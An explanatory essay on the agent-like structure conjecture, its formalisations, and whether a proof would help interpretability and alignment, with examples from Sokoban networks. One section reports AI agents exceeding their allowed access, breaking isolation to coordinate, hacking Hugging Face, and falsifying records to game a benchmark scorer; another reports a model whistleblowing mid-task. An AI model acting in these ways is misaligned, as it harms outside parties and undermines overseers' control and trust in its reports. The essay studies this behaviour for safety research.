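# Would a proof that agent-like behavior implies agent-like structure matter for AI alignment?

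## What is the agent-like structure conjecture, and has it been proved?

The agent-like structure conjecture is, roughly, the unproved claim that if a system reliably steers the world into a narrow set of outcomes across many different circumstances, then its internal structure probably includes a model of the world, a representation of goals and a process that searches for plans. AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and the conjecture comes from agent foundations, the branch that tries to define agents mathematically. Its proposers also call it the agent structure problem, which is a more accurate name because none of them has stated the claim precisely enough to prove.

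Developers can watch what a trained AI model does on thousands of tasks, but they know much less about how it does it. A theorem showing that certain performance implies a certain internal structure would let them infer something about that structure from tests they already run.

### Behavior and structure

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in a building where some doors are shut on any given day. One version of its controller keeps a map, marks a door as shut when the robot runs into it, and searches the map for the shortest remaining route. Another version stores a table with one action for every sequence of sensor readings the robot could receive, and only looks up the right row. If an engineer fills the table by copying what the first controller would do in each case, the two robots move identically on every day and in every building the table covers, so nobody could tell them apart by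 watching.

Both controllers are policies, which in this literature commonly means anything that receives observations and returns actions, whether or not there is an agent inside. The map is a world model, an internal representation that the controller can use to predict how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. The route-finder is a planner, or search process, which can take any of a broad range of goals and return a plan for achieving it. A policy with a world model, a planner and a representation of its goals has agent-like structure. The other controller is a lookup table and has none of these parts.

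In *Behavior versus structure*, the research group Dovetail compares behavior to a function and structure to an algorithm. Quicksort and bubble sort return the same sorted list by different steps, so they are two algorithms for one function. Each computable function can be implemented by infinitely many algorithms. Length and running time are properties of the algorithm, so a researcher can rule out some of the possible internal structures of a well-behaved policy by limiting either one.

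Lookup tables show why a limit of that kind matters. A table can behave like an agent without having an agent's structure, so behavior doesn't logically guarantee structure, but no one will ever encounter a large table. If each observation is a single bit, a table that covers 20 steps needs about 2.1 million rows, one that covers 40 steps needs about 2.2 trillion, and one that covers 300 steps needs more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe. The hard cases are policies that are far too small to be lookup tables but don't look much like planners either.

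### Garrabrant's question

On 23 August 2019, Scott Garrabrant, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked on the forum LessWrong whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture. (The date comes from *Agent-Structure Problem*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject.) He said he did not know what either term should mean, and asked whether anyone could define them so that the implication was true, useful and faithful to the original idea. He mostly expected the answer to be no, but thought the attempt was worthwhile because a positive answer would be very useful and the effort might help settle what the terms should mean.

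Garrabrant did not accept the lookup table as a direct counterexample. Somebody has to fill in the table, and perhaps the only way to find one that behaves like an agent is to search with something that has agent-like architecture. A short program that prints every possible table fails for a similar reason, because an agent may have to pick out the right one. This led him to a longer version of the claim, that agent-like behavior in a program requires agent-like architecture in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that drew your attention to it.

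Garrabrant saw two dangers. The first is that the theorem is true by definition if "agent-like behavior" simply means behavior that only agent-like architecture can produce. The second comes from Rice's theorem, by which no general procedure can determine any non-trivial fact about what a program computes from its code. This makes a neat match between a class of behaviors and a class of program texts look suspicious. He hoped a probabilistic claim that took the whole causal history into account might avoid this second problem.

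Counting a system's causal history makes the claim easier to defend but less useful. People are the clearest examples of agents, and they design and train every neural network, so any trained network has agent-like structure in its history, whatever it is like inside. The theorem might therefore hold for a trained model only because of the engineers who built it, which would be of little help to someone trying to learn what is inside the model. A commenter raised the *Sphex* wasp, which repeats a fixed routine whenever it meets the same stimulus, and asked whether the real agent might be the wasp together with the evolution that shaped it. Garrabrant replied that he wanted a definition general enough to cover evolution, although he suspected that evolution alone could not get much beyond wasp-like behavior unless it produced a searcher inside the animal.

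### Wentworth's version and the bounty

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, drew the boundary around the system itself. His version grew out of a broader programme, proposed in *Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021), to find results about which kinds of agent natural selection, machine-learning training or competition for profit will produce. A selection theorem states that systems selected for some kind of performance must have some stated property. Wentworth allowed such theorems to be narrow, so one might establish something about an agent's goals but nothing about its world model or internal architecture.

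The agent-like structure conjecture would be an unusually ambitious member of the family. Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, wrote it out and offered a prize for a solution, and Wentworth (2022) later explained in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* what he would accept as one. The premise is that a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a relatively small portion of their possible states. The conclusion is that the system very likely has an internal world model and a search process, with the probability approaching 1 as the system grows, gains optimization power, or "whatever".

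Wentworth added "robustly" to the conjecture after a reader pointed out the gap. Readers' proposed counterexamples show why the word is needed. A nuclear bomb has large and predictable effects at a distance. A pathogen can make a whole population cough. A computer with a timer and an undisclosed software exploit can take over thousands of other machines without having a world model. Another commenter answered that the exploit works only until someone patches it and the pathogen only until its hosts build up immunity, whereas a system able to plan would look for another way in. The bomb does the same thing whatever surrounds it, so the premise might also have to require actions that fit the circumstances. Nobody rebutted the example of a species that spreads into new territory and reshapes it through natural selection. The same commenter admitted that asking whether natural selection has a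 world model and a planner makes one doubt those concepts.

Wentworth was more exact about the conclusion. By "search" he meant a subsystem that accepts a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that does well on it. The subsystem need not list and score every possible action, but it must be separable from everything around it, which he defined using Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables separating one part of a system from the rest, so that once you know their values, the inside gives you no further information about the outside. For example, suppose a restaurant kitchen is connected to the dining room only by a hatch, through which order slips go in and dishes come out. Someone who has read every slip and seen every dish can learn nothing more about the dining room by walking into the kitchen. In Wentworth's subsystem, the goal and the plan correspond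 to the slip and the dish.

The world model needs a blanket too, although Wentworth was less sure what should pass through it. Observations go in, and the planner must be able to query the model, but he called the form of those queries a wide-open question. Goals would probably contain pointers into the model, since a goal has to be about something. He also allowed the blankets to be slightly imperfect. For example, a cosmic ray may flip a bit in a world model without spoiling the separation, because the flip carries practically no information from outside.

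Under his rules for judging solutions, a proof of behavioral equivalence doesn't count, so a solution must show more than that a system acts *as if* it had a world model or maximized some quantity. The mathematical framework also has to be rich enough to describe the everyday world, which rules out environments with no hidden state or too few states. He also required a disproof to hold in every realistic framework, although a proof may use any one of them.

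A commenter raised a sharper objection to the demand for separable parts by comparing two agents. The first fits a world model and then improves a plan by gradient descent, that is, by many small adjustments in whichever direction raises the score. The second samples a batch of candidate world models at each step, rates how well each fits the evidence, and adjusts the plan using all of them, weighted by those ratings. It never stores a best model or a settled set of beliefs. The commenter argued that the second agent should eventually reach the same plan, though with more computation. If that is right, even perfect steering does not by itself guarantee the separation that Wentworth wants, and the conjecture needs a further premise. The commenter named efficiency as the obvious candidate, since perhaps the least computationally demanding way to act well keeps modelling and planning apart,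 but nobody in the exchange showed that it does.

Kwa offered $5,000 for a precise theorem statement with a full proof, provided the winner finished before Wentworth did. A disproof also qualified if it came with a proof of some well-motivated weaker statement, and partial contributions would earn a proportional share. The prize was to shrink to zero over about twelve months, so the offer would have expired in 2023. The amount was modest for what Kwa considered a major advance, and the offer's expiry is weak evidence about how hard the problem is.

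### Altair's loose formalism

Alex Altair has made the most detailed attempt to state the idea mathematically, leading a small team on it in early 2024 at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. The project was too short to find and prove a theorem. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) lists the objects that a theorem would need and describes how they would fit together.

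The policy and the environment interact in a loop. At each step, the environment emits an observation, the policy updates its memory and returns an action, and the action changes the environment's state. Altair represents each observation and each action as a single bit. He also keeps the policy outside the environment, which he admits is a simplification, since real AI systems run on hardware that is part of the world they act on.

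The class of environments the policy faces must be varied, because a trick can succeed in a narrow one. For example, if every environment were a maze without loops and the score depended only on reaching the exit, a policy that followed the left-hand wall would always succeed, yet it has no interesting agent-like structure. The policies must also belong to a class of something like programs, since a bare input-output function has no internal structure to examine. This class should include lookup tables, ideal and approximate maximizers, and the kinds of algorithm that trained networks run.

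The next component is a performance measure, perf(π, t), a single number for how well policy π has done by step t across all the environments. Altair leaves the choice of measure almost entirely open. He considers expected utility the most natural candidate, which assigns a value to each state of the environment and a probability to each environment, then averages. He points out that this does not assume the conclusion, because a policy can score well on a utility function without being organized as a maximizer of it.

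Once policies have scores, one can discard every policy that falls below a threshold. This doesn't exclude lookup tables, since a table could copy any well-performing policy, so Altair also caps each policy's description length at n symbols. A table needs a row for every observation sequence, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with time, so a fixed cap excludes the large tables once the run is long enough. To avoid excluding every competent policy as well, Altair requires n to be at least the length of some policy that is an agent. The threshold also needs adjusting, because only finitely many things can happen in t steps, and a required score that rises forever would eventually exclude every policy. Altair replaces it with δ, the distance from ideal performance.

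What remains is a set, POL(t, δ, n), of policies that come within δ of the ideal after t steps and have descriptions no longer than n. The last object is struct(π), the degree of agent structure, which runs from 0 to 1. An ideal agent scores 1 and a lookup table perhaps 0. The hoped-for theorem would supply a function ε such that, for every policy π in the set,

struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n).

Given a model's size, how long it ran and how well it did, the theorem would give a lower bound on its degree of agent structure. If ε were 0.1, every surviving policy would score at least 0.9. If ε were always 1, the bound would be zero and would rule nothing out. Altair therefore wants ε to fall to 0, raising the bound to its maximum, as runs get longer and performance gets closer to ideal. (His formula has δ going to infinity, but δ is a shortfall, so it should go to 0. The slip seems to be left over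 from the earlier version with a rising threshold.) He allows that the limit might hold only for run length or only for performance, or might fail entirely if some policies become perfect in the limit without having any agent structure.

The length cap rules out tables, and the variety of environments rules out short tricks such as following the wall. Nothing in the formalism yet shows that the programs that remain are all agents. Some might be another kind of compact program, perhaps one like the sampling planner above, which isn't a table but still lacks the separate parts.

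Altair writes that the result is "still not a conjecture", because he has given most of the objects only a type signature, which specifies their inputs and outputs. The largest gap is struct, the degree of agent structure. Altair told a reader that his team was not yet discussing how to measure it. He added that the bound would miss an agent hidden inside a policy if the agent had no effect on performance during the measured period, though the agent should show up in the limit.

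### Has anyone stated or proved it since?

The conjecture seems not to have been proved as of October 2026. Dovetail, which counts Altair's post as the statement of its own version, calls the claim a "pre-formal conjecture" in its *Agent structure problem*. LessWrong's index, last edited in March 2026, lists eight posts, and none of their titles announces a proof, though the index may be incomplete. Better evidence is that researchers were still publishing partial results in 2026. Cross (2026), in *Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured*, shows that simple machines with a fixed number of internal states must share a certain feature if they perform robustly, and presents this as a step towards solving the problem.

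Other recent theorems take a different approach and make partial progress toward the conjecture. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends an earlier proof that one can compute an approximate model of the environment from a capable agent's choices. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much an optimal policy reveals about its environment, and leaves suboptimal policies for later work. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that agents with good average performance on suitable families of tasks must have predictive memory. Unlike the conjecture, these results are proved and have precise assumptions, but none of them establishes that an agent contains a separable planner.

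### Four tests for a future theorem

Someone may yet prove a version of the agent-like structure conjecture. Whether the proof would matter for alignment depends on the version, and four questions help to tell the versions apart.

- Is the conclusion about internals? A result that a policy acts as if it had a world model leaves the planner and the lookup table on the same footing, and so does a result that an outsider could reconstruct a model by watching the policy's choices.
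- Does the guarantee hold at finite size? Altair's hoped-for bound reaches its maximum only in a limit. A real model has a fixed number of parameters, a finite record of performance and some remaining errors, and at those values ε might still be close to 1.
- Do the assumptions fit trained models? The theorem will need some class of environments, some measure of performance and probably some cap on length or computation. Gradient descent on a large network may not select for short or efficient programs in the sense that the proof requires.
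- Would anyone act differently on it? An interpretability researcher (someone who studies the internal workings of trained models) might search for different parts, or a developer might decline to deploy a system. If they would do the same things without the theorem, its value lies elsewhere, perhaps in clearer concepts.

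## If behavior does the harm, why would internal structure matter?

The premise of the agent-like structure conjecture is that a system already steers the world robustly. If it steers toward a bad outcome, it is equally dangerous whether a planner or a lookup table does the steering. A developer who can show that a system is doing this already has enough reason to stop it, and finding a planner inside wouldn't change that decision. If the developer can't show that the system steers robustly, they can't apply the theorem.

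People who work on the conjecture also describe the danger in terms of behavior. In *Agent*, Dovetail says the dangerous phenomenon is something that strongly optimizes the state of the world and would do so in any of a wide variety of environments. Planning alone is not enough to cause harm. A chess program models the board, searches for good moves and has a goal, but it can affect only the board.

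Dovetail argues that agent-like behavior implies a world model. Actions that work in one environment will backfire in another, so a system that succeeds in all of them must use its observations to tell which one it is in. This is right, but a lookup table also uses its observations to select which row to read. The argument shows that the system's actions depend on information about its surroundings, but not that anything inside the system resembles a map of them.

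### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's view of agency supports the objection. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Taking the physical stance means working from its matter and the laws of physics, as with a rock sliding down a slope. Taking the design stance means assuming it will do what it was designed to do, as most people do with a laptop. Taking the intentional stance means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Someone playing against a chess computer can predict this way that it won't make obvious blunders, without knowing anything about its program.

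On Dennett's view, to be an agent is to be reliably predictable from the intentional stance, so it is a mistake to ask further whether the computer *really* has beliefs and goals. The attribution depends partly on the observer. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict human society particle by particle, and who would no more need to mention people's beliefs than people need to mention a thermostat's. But he did not think agency depended only on the observer, because the patterns that make the intentional stance work are objectively there in the behavior.

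If Dennett is right, the planner and the table that copies it perfectly are equally agents. The conjecture would still be meaningful, because whether a policy contains a separate search process is an ordinary question about mechanism. But finding a search process would not help establish that the system is an agent, so anyone who cares about finding one needs a practical reason. Dennett's account allows for such a reason, because predictions from the intentional stance can fail in unusual conditions, and someone who knows the mechanism has a better chance of knowing when.

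### A planner and a table that pass the same tests

Suppose the parcel robot works in a building with four doors. Three open onto corridors and the fourth opens onto a laboratory that the robot is supposed to stay out of. The route through the laboratory is 15 metres long, and the shortest corridor route is 40. Before the robot sets out, sensors report which doors are open. The testers keep the laboratory locked and try every combination of the other three doors, which makes eight tests. One controller searches a map for the shortest open route. The other has a table with eight rows, one for each test, and waits in any situation the table doesn't cover. The robot makes the same movements with either controller in all eight tests.

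Then somebody leaves the laboratory unlocked. The planner sends its robot through the laboratory, while the robot with the table waits at the loading bay. An engineer who knew how each controller worked could have predicted both results without a ninth test. She would also have known that the first robot had no rule against entering the laboratory and had stayed out only because the door was locked.

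The best reason to care about structure is that developers cannot test an AI model in every situation it will meet. Some of the situations that worry them most, such as a real chance to act unobserved, are hard to stage convincingly.

But the engineer needed to know more than whether a planner was present. The planner would have gone around the laboratory if its map had shown no way out of the far side, or if its goal had been the shortest route that avoids the laboratory. And the table would also have sent its robot through the laboratory if its eight missing rows had been copied from the planner. A proof of the conjecture would show only that a world model, a planner and a representation of goals exist. That would give the engineer a useful reason to expect purposeful behavior in the new situation, but she would still have to find out what the purpose was.

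### Where to intervene

Knowing the structure may also show people where to make a change. In the planner, marking the laboratory as closed on the map keeps the robot out in all eight situations where the door is unlocked. In the completed table, the engineer must correct eight rows. If the building had 20 doors, she would have to correct 524,288 rows. A trained network offers this benefit only if someone can find the relevant part and edit it, which no existence proof guarantees.

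Many ways of preventing harm, such as locking the laboratory again or switching the robot off, work on both controllers regardless of their internal structure. Structure matters more when a barrier is incomplete. Suppose someone locks the laboratory door but opens a second entrance, and the route through it is still shorter than any corridor. The planner will use the new entrance once the map shows it. The table will still send the robot down a corridor, or keep it at the loading bay if the corridors are shut, because none of its rows covers a second entrance. But this is another prediction about an untested situation, so much of the argument that structure matters for intervention depends on the argument that it matters for prediction.

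### Does the premise already assume the answer?

The eight tests would not have shown that the first robot contained a planner, because an eight-row table also passes them. To rule out the table, the testers would need more varied tests, and the obvious variation is to unlock the fourth door. They would then see the robot drive through the laboratory, and so would learn of the danger without a theorem.

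The same problem arises for the conjecture in general. If its premise covers every environment the system will ever meet, it already includes the system's success in all of them, so knowing that the system contains a planner adds no information about the outcome. If the premise covers only some class of tested environments, the theorem still implies a planner, but predicting what happens in other environments also requires that the world model stays accurate there and that the goal stays the same. The conjecture guarantees neither, and a theorem that assumes good performance under changed conditions assumes the generalization instead of proving it.

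Ordinary statistics are often enough for new situations that resemble the tests. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of at most *n* bits, and a program that fails in more than 1% of situations has less than a 0.99ᵐ chance of passing *m* random tests. The product of these two numbers is an upper bound on the chance that any such program passes every test. For programs of up to 1,000 bits, about 70,000 passes are enough for 99% confidence that the program fails in no more than 1% of situations from the same source. Like Altair's formalism, this argument uses a cap on length and a record of good performance, but it needs no claim about planners. It doesn't apply when the new situations come from a different source. A theorem about structure would be most useful in those situations, but its premise may not hold there.

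The charge of circularity doesn't apply to everything a proof would show, however, because the conclusion would contain information that the premise does not. In Wentworth's version, the planner must accept a fairly broad range of goals. A proof would therefore imply that a system that people have only seen pursue one outcome has a part that could pursue many others if something changed its goal.

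The theorem could also be useful in reverse. If robust steering requires a planner, then a developer who finds no planner in a model can conclude that it will not steer robustly, even in situations that nobody has tested. This would answer the objection, because the developer would learn something before any harmful behavior appeared. But the conjecture is only that a planner is *probably* present, and a probable claim can become much weaker when reversed. Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 models steer robustly and the theorem guarantees that 90% of those contain planners. Up to 90 models could then steer robustly without one. If only 100 of the 1,000 models lack planners, up to 90% of the models that pass the inspection could be dangerous. If 500 models steer robustly and 500 lack planners, the figure is at most 10%. So how much a developer learns from finding no planner depends on how common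 planners are, which the theorem would not establish.

### What METR learned without a theorem

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published in August, describes what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

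The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. They had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, but the agents' actions fit the explanation. Agents had already worked out how to produce the answers the benchmark asked for, but they held back because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI was running no such check.

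It is hard to explain why agents that already had the right answers would spend days trying to fool a scorer unless we attribute that false belief to them. Explaining behavior by attributing beliefs is called taking the intentional stance, and here it produced a good explanation without anyone looking inside the model.

Some of the conclusions are harder to extend to new situations. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the findings, that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they put much effort into falsifying records to trick the scorer. An agent that only wants to get past an automatic check might behave well on a task it can solve honestly, while one that wants to hide from people might not. The records show what the agents wrote and did that week, but are weaker evidence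 of what the agents would do on a different task or with a human watching.

The terms of the inquiry kept the investigators from examining how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI requested the analysis. OpenAI also set the dates, and nearly all of the evidence came from 7 to 13 July. It had shut down the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, so the investigators could not query it. They also had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind about 5% of the agents. It made mistakes and often took the agents' point of view uncritically. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* complained that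 nobody could ask what the agents would have done if circumstances had been slightly different.

Researchers can investigate that kind of question without a theorem if they can run the model. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues asked the language model Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's email to investors. The company's files revealed that its main client was using its product to monitor an ethnic minority. The model blew the whistle in 65% of runs. The rate fell to 35% when the researchers removed the ethically troubling content, and to about 3% when they removed several suspected reasons together. The model's explanations were a poorer guide, since it cited another reason more often than the ethical concern, which had the largest effect.

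The method has limits too. Moving the story from Myanmar to Sweden had an effect only after the researchers had removed several stronger reasons. Singh and colleagues also warn that it can be hard to tell what a change to the prompt actually alters. And someone has to think of the right variation to test, just as someone had to think of unlocking the laboratory.

A proof of the conjecture would have added little to METR's inquiry. At best it would have shown that the model probably contained a planner, but not what the planner's goal was. It also would not have explained why one agent recognized the attack as malicious and stayed out of it while hundreds of others, nearly all running on the same model, took part. The investigators needed access to the model to study either question further.

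## Would a proof tell interpretability researchers what to look for?

Researchers who can run a model can usually also inspect its weights and the values it computes on the way to an answer. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out from these numbers which algorithm a trained network runs. They work from the bottom up, finding out what small pieces of the network respond to and then trying to fit the pieces together. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair describes his problem as approaching the same black box from the top down. From a theorem, researchers would learn what the large parts are, and they would then look for the pieces that make them up.

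Altair's working hypothesis roughly describes how the parts operate. The world model starts without information about which environment it is in and updates as observations arrive, much as in Bayesian inference. The planning module picks out candidate actions and uses the world model to predict their outcomes. The representation of values determines which outcome the system prefers, and the system takes the corresponding action. In *Defining agents*, Dovetail hopes to find something more practical, a formal criterion for whether a system contains an agent and, if so, where the agent is. Dovetail expects that detecting an agent would involve finding its world model and values, which could help interpretability.

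Interpretability researchers could use help with definitions. *Searching for Search* (2022), a post about looking for search processes inside networks, says that nobody quite knows what "search" is. There are clear examples, but the range of possible search algorithms seems much larger than they suggest, and the post says it is very unclear which ones networks learn.

### Retargeting the search

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes that if researchers found a planner, they could align the model by replacing the planner's goal. He calls this retargeting the search. They would identify the planner and the model's internal concept for whatever they want it to pursue, such as the user's intention. Then they would rewire the planner, or set its input, so that it works toward that concept.

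In the parcel robot, an engineer would replace "take the shortest route" with "take the shortest route that avoids the laboratory". This is a better fix than marking the laboratory door as closed on the map, because the planner would also avoid a second entrance if the map showed that it led to the laboratory.

Wentworth says retargeting would eliminate the inner alignment problem, which is that a trained model may pursue a different goal from the one its developers trained it on. The developers would still have to choose a good goal. He doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, because with one, a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expects that developers would have to retarget the planner repeatedly during training, while it was only partly formed.

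The proposal assumes that the model has an internal concept matching the intended goal, and that training produces a planner that accepts many goals. Wentworth bases the assumption about concepts on the natural abstraction hypothesis (roughly, that different learning systems tend to arrive at the same concepts). A proof of the conjecture would support only the assumption about planners, at least for systems that steer robustly. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) warns that even if a model has concepts for the things people care about, those concepts could be very fuzzy.

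The engineer also needs three things from the theorem itself. The parts must be separable, or changing the goal might damage the map. She must know the form in which the planner accepts a goal, because she can't enter English directly into a network's activations. She also needs a way to find the parts. In Wentworth's version of the conjecture, the parts are separable, and the planner takes in goals and produces plans. But the conjecture doesn't specify how a network would encode goals or plans, and it includes no method for finding the parts.

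Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* that the systems people care about will contain such a planner. That is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, so he considered it unlikely to begin with, and the arguments for it seemed weak to him. He also argued that search is inefficient. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the work is generating good candidates. If the parcel robot generates ten delivery routes and picks the shortest, changing how it picks can only make it choose a different delivery route.

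Wentworth replied that heuristics, the rules of thumb that speed up a search, can be general too. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a useful guide for any start and end points. He pictured a planner that calls itself on smaller problems. Engineers would retarget only the outermost call, so the planner could still set its own subgoals. Shah accepted that a trained system could be built this way and that his own efficiency argument did not clearly apply to it, but he still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to the tasks they were trained on.

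Another commenter used the chess program Stockfish to show how specialization makes a program harder to repurpose. Stockfish combines a search, which could serve other goals, with heuristics that are only good for winning. If the goal were to keep as many pawns as possible instead, the search would still run, but the heuristics would no longer help and the table of solved endgames would probably need recomputing from scratch.

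Stockfish shows that a planner can accept a new goal but pursue it badly. A proof of Wentworth's version would partly answer this objection, because he defines a planner as something that does well on a fairly broad range of goals. Proving only that a system does some kind of search over plans would not answer it.

### A planner that never stores a world model

Wentworth's definition requires separable parts. The main objection to it is the sampling planner described earlier, which Alex Flint proposed in the comments on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*.

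In each round it samples N candidate world models, m₁ to m_N. Let p be the plan, U(p, m) how well the plan would do if model m were true, and w(m) the rating for how well m fits the evidence. The round then changes the plan by

Δp = η × [w(m₁)∇U(p, m₁) + … + w(m_N)∇U(p, m_N)],

where η sets the size of the step and ∇U is the direction in which a small change to the plan helps most. Suppose the agent samples evenly from all the models it considers possible, and w(m) is proportional to the probability of m given the evidence. Then the average step points in the direction that most improves the plan's expected result, given everything the evidence supports. An agent that first worked out its beliefs and then planned with them would push its plan the same way.

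Flint therefore argues that both agents should end up with the same plan. He relies on convergence proofs for stochastic gradient descent, the method of taking many small, noisy steps. For complicated problems, such proofs often guarantee only a plan that no small change would improve, so the two agents might settle on different plans. But his main point, that the sampling agent never stores its overall beliefs, doesn't depend on the plans being the same.

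A building with 20 doors illustrates the extra computation that Flint concedes. There are 1,048,576 combinations of open and shut doors, and only one matches today's sensor readings. If the agent samples 100 maps at a time, the right map turns up about once in 10,500 batches, and with accurate sensors all the other batches are wasted. The ordinary controller reads the sensors once, fills in its map and starts looking for a route.

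The need for efficiency might force a process to separate modelling from planning, and Flint gave an example in which it does. A computer deploys simple robots each day, keeps the ones that collected the most of some resource, and deploys more like them. It's hard to say where the world model is in this process. To speed it up, the computer learns from video of the robots to predict how any robot program will perform, then searches for programs with good predictions. The computer now has a world model and a planner. But Flint doubted that every efficient process would have this structure. Human engineers have settled on it, but it may be one of several.

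The objection affects how to state the theorem. Flint's planner is a short program, so Altair's cap on description length would not exclude it, but a cap on running time might.

It is less clear that the planner lacks separable parts. A reader asked Flint whether it must still do some modelling independently of planning. As written, Flint's algorithm samples and rates models in some steps and adjusts the plan in another. The planning step needs only a list of weighted models from the modelling steps, and a weighted list of possibilities is a standard way to represent uncertain beliefs. One could therefore call the modelling steps a world model. Flint suspected that he could tangle the steps further, but he did not show how.

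A theorem could avoid the objection by defining "world model" broadly enough to include a stream of discarded guesses. But the theorem would then be a poorer guide, because a researcher who knew that a network contained a world model in this sense still wouldn't know whether to look for a stored map.

### Why existence doesn't give location

If somebody proved that every network of some kind contains a separable planner, a researcher with one of these networks would still have to find the planner. One network that several teams have studied, described below, has three layers of 32 channels each, where a channel is a grid of numbers that the network updates as it runs. If the planner were some set of these 96 channels, there would be 2⁹⁶ possible sets, or about 8 × 10²⁸.

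The planner might not correspond to individual channels. If two successive layers only multiply and add, an engineer can multiply the first layer's output by any invertible matrix and build the inverse into the second layer. The network behaves the same, but a quantity that was in one channel can now be spread over many. A theorem whose premise is about behavior applies equally to both versions, so it can't distinguish them.

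Some proofs come with a method. If a proof worked by extracting the planner from a network's internal values, researchers could try to run the extraction. Existing proofs that recover a world model by querying a policy are constructive, but they build the model outside the network. The definitions might also be useful without the proof. Stating Wentworth's version precisely requires a way to measure whether a part is separable. Researchers with a candidate planner could then check whether, once the goal and the plan are known, knowing the planner's internal values helps predict anything more about the rest of the network. They would still need to find candidates to test.

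### Planning in Sokoban networks

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a network that plays the game well. They trained it by model-free reinforcement learning, which means it learned from rewards without a built-in world model. It behaved as if it planned. For example, its solve rate rose by 4.7% when it received the first observation ten times, which gave it extra time to compute before moving.

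Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, investigated whether the network really was planning. They first guessed what a plan would look like. What happens to a square in Sokoban depends on its neighbors, so they expected the network to record, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it.

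The researchers tested the guess with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal values. The smallest probes had only 160 parameters, too few to solve puzzles on their own, and did far better than similar probes given only the board. The decoded plans grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and became more accurate when the network had extra time.

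A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plans. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and the network normally took the short one. They then added the probe's pattern for "never step here" along the short route, and its pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. The network solved 90% to 99% of the levels by the long route, depending on which layer they edited. With random patterns of similar size, it did so in 28% to 34% of the levels, and results varied widely between patterns. In a similar test with a box, the figures were 56% to 81% for the probe's patterns and 4% to 32% for random ones.

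In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network of the same design and could read its plan without probes. In 59 of its 96 channels, a high value on a square means that a box or the player will later move from there in a particular direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the 59 lowered it by 41.3%. The researchers could not find a pattern in 21 of the network's channels.

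They also worked out from the weights how the network builds a plan. Small filters extend a path by one square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase it so that another can form. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but the researchers used this knowledge to get it to solve a 40 × 40 level by multiplying the path-extending filters by 1.4.

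These findings are good evidence that a trained network can contain a planner, but the parts are not where Wentworth's definition would lead researchers to look. The filters that extend a path also encode where each move leads, so the same weights do some of the modelling and some of the searching. Taufeeque and colleagues think the values in the path channels also resemble estimates of how good each move is. The world model, the planner and the values therefore overlap. Flint had this kind of overlap in mind, although his algorithm was different. There may be a more abstract way to divide the network into separate parts, but Taufeeque and colleagues do not describe one.

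A theorem would probably not have changed this search much. Researchers already suspected a planner from the network's behavior. They still needed a good guess about the form of its plans, and Bush and colleagues based theirs on the rules of Sokoban. A theorem general enough to cover every environment would not have supplied that guess, because it would contain nothing about squares or boxes.

### Planning ahead in language models

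A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it is less obvious that it plans. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found evidence of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a line of verse about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They found an internal representation of "rabbit", and changing that representation altered both the rhyming word and the words leading up to it.

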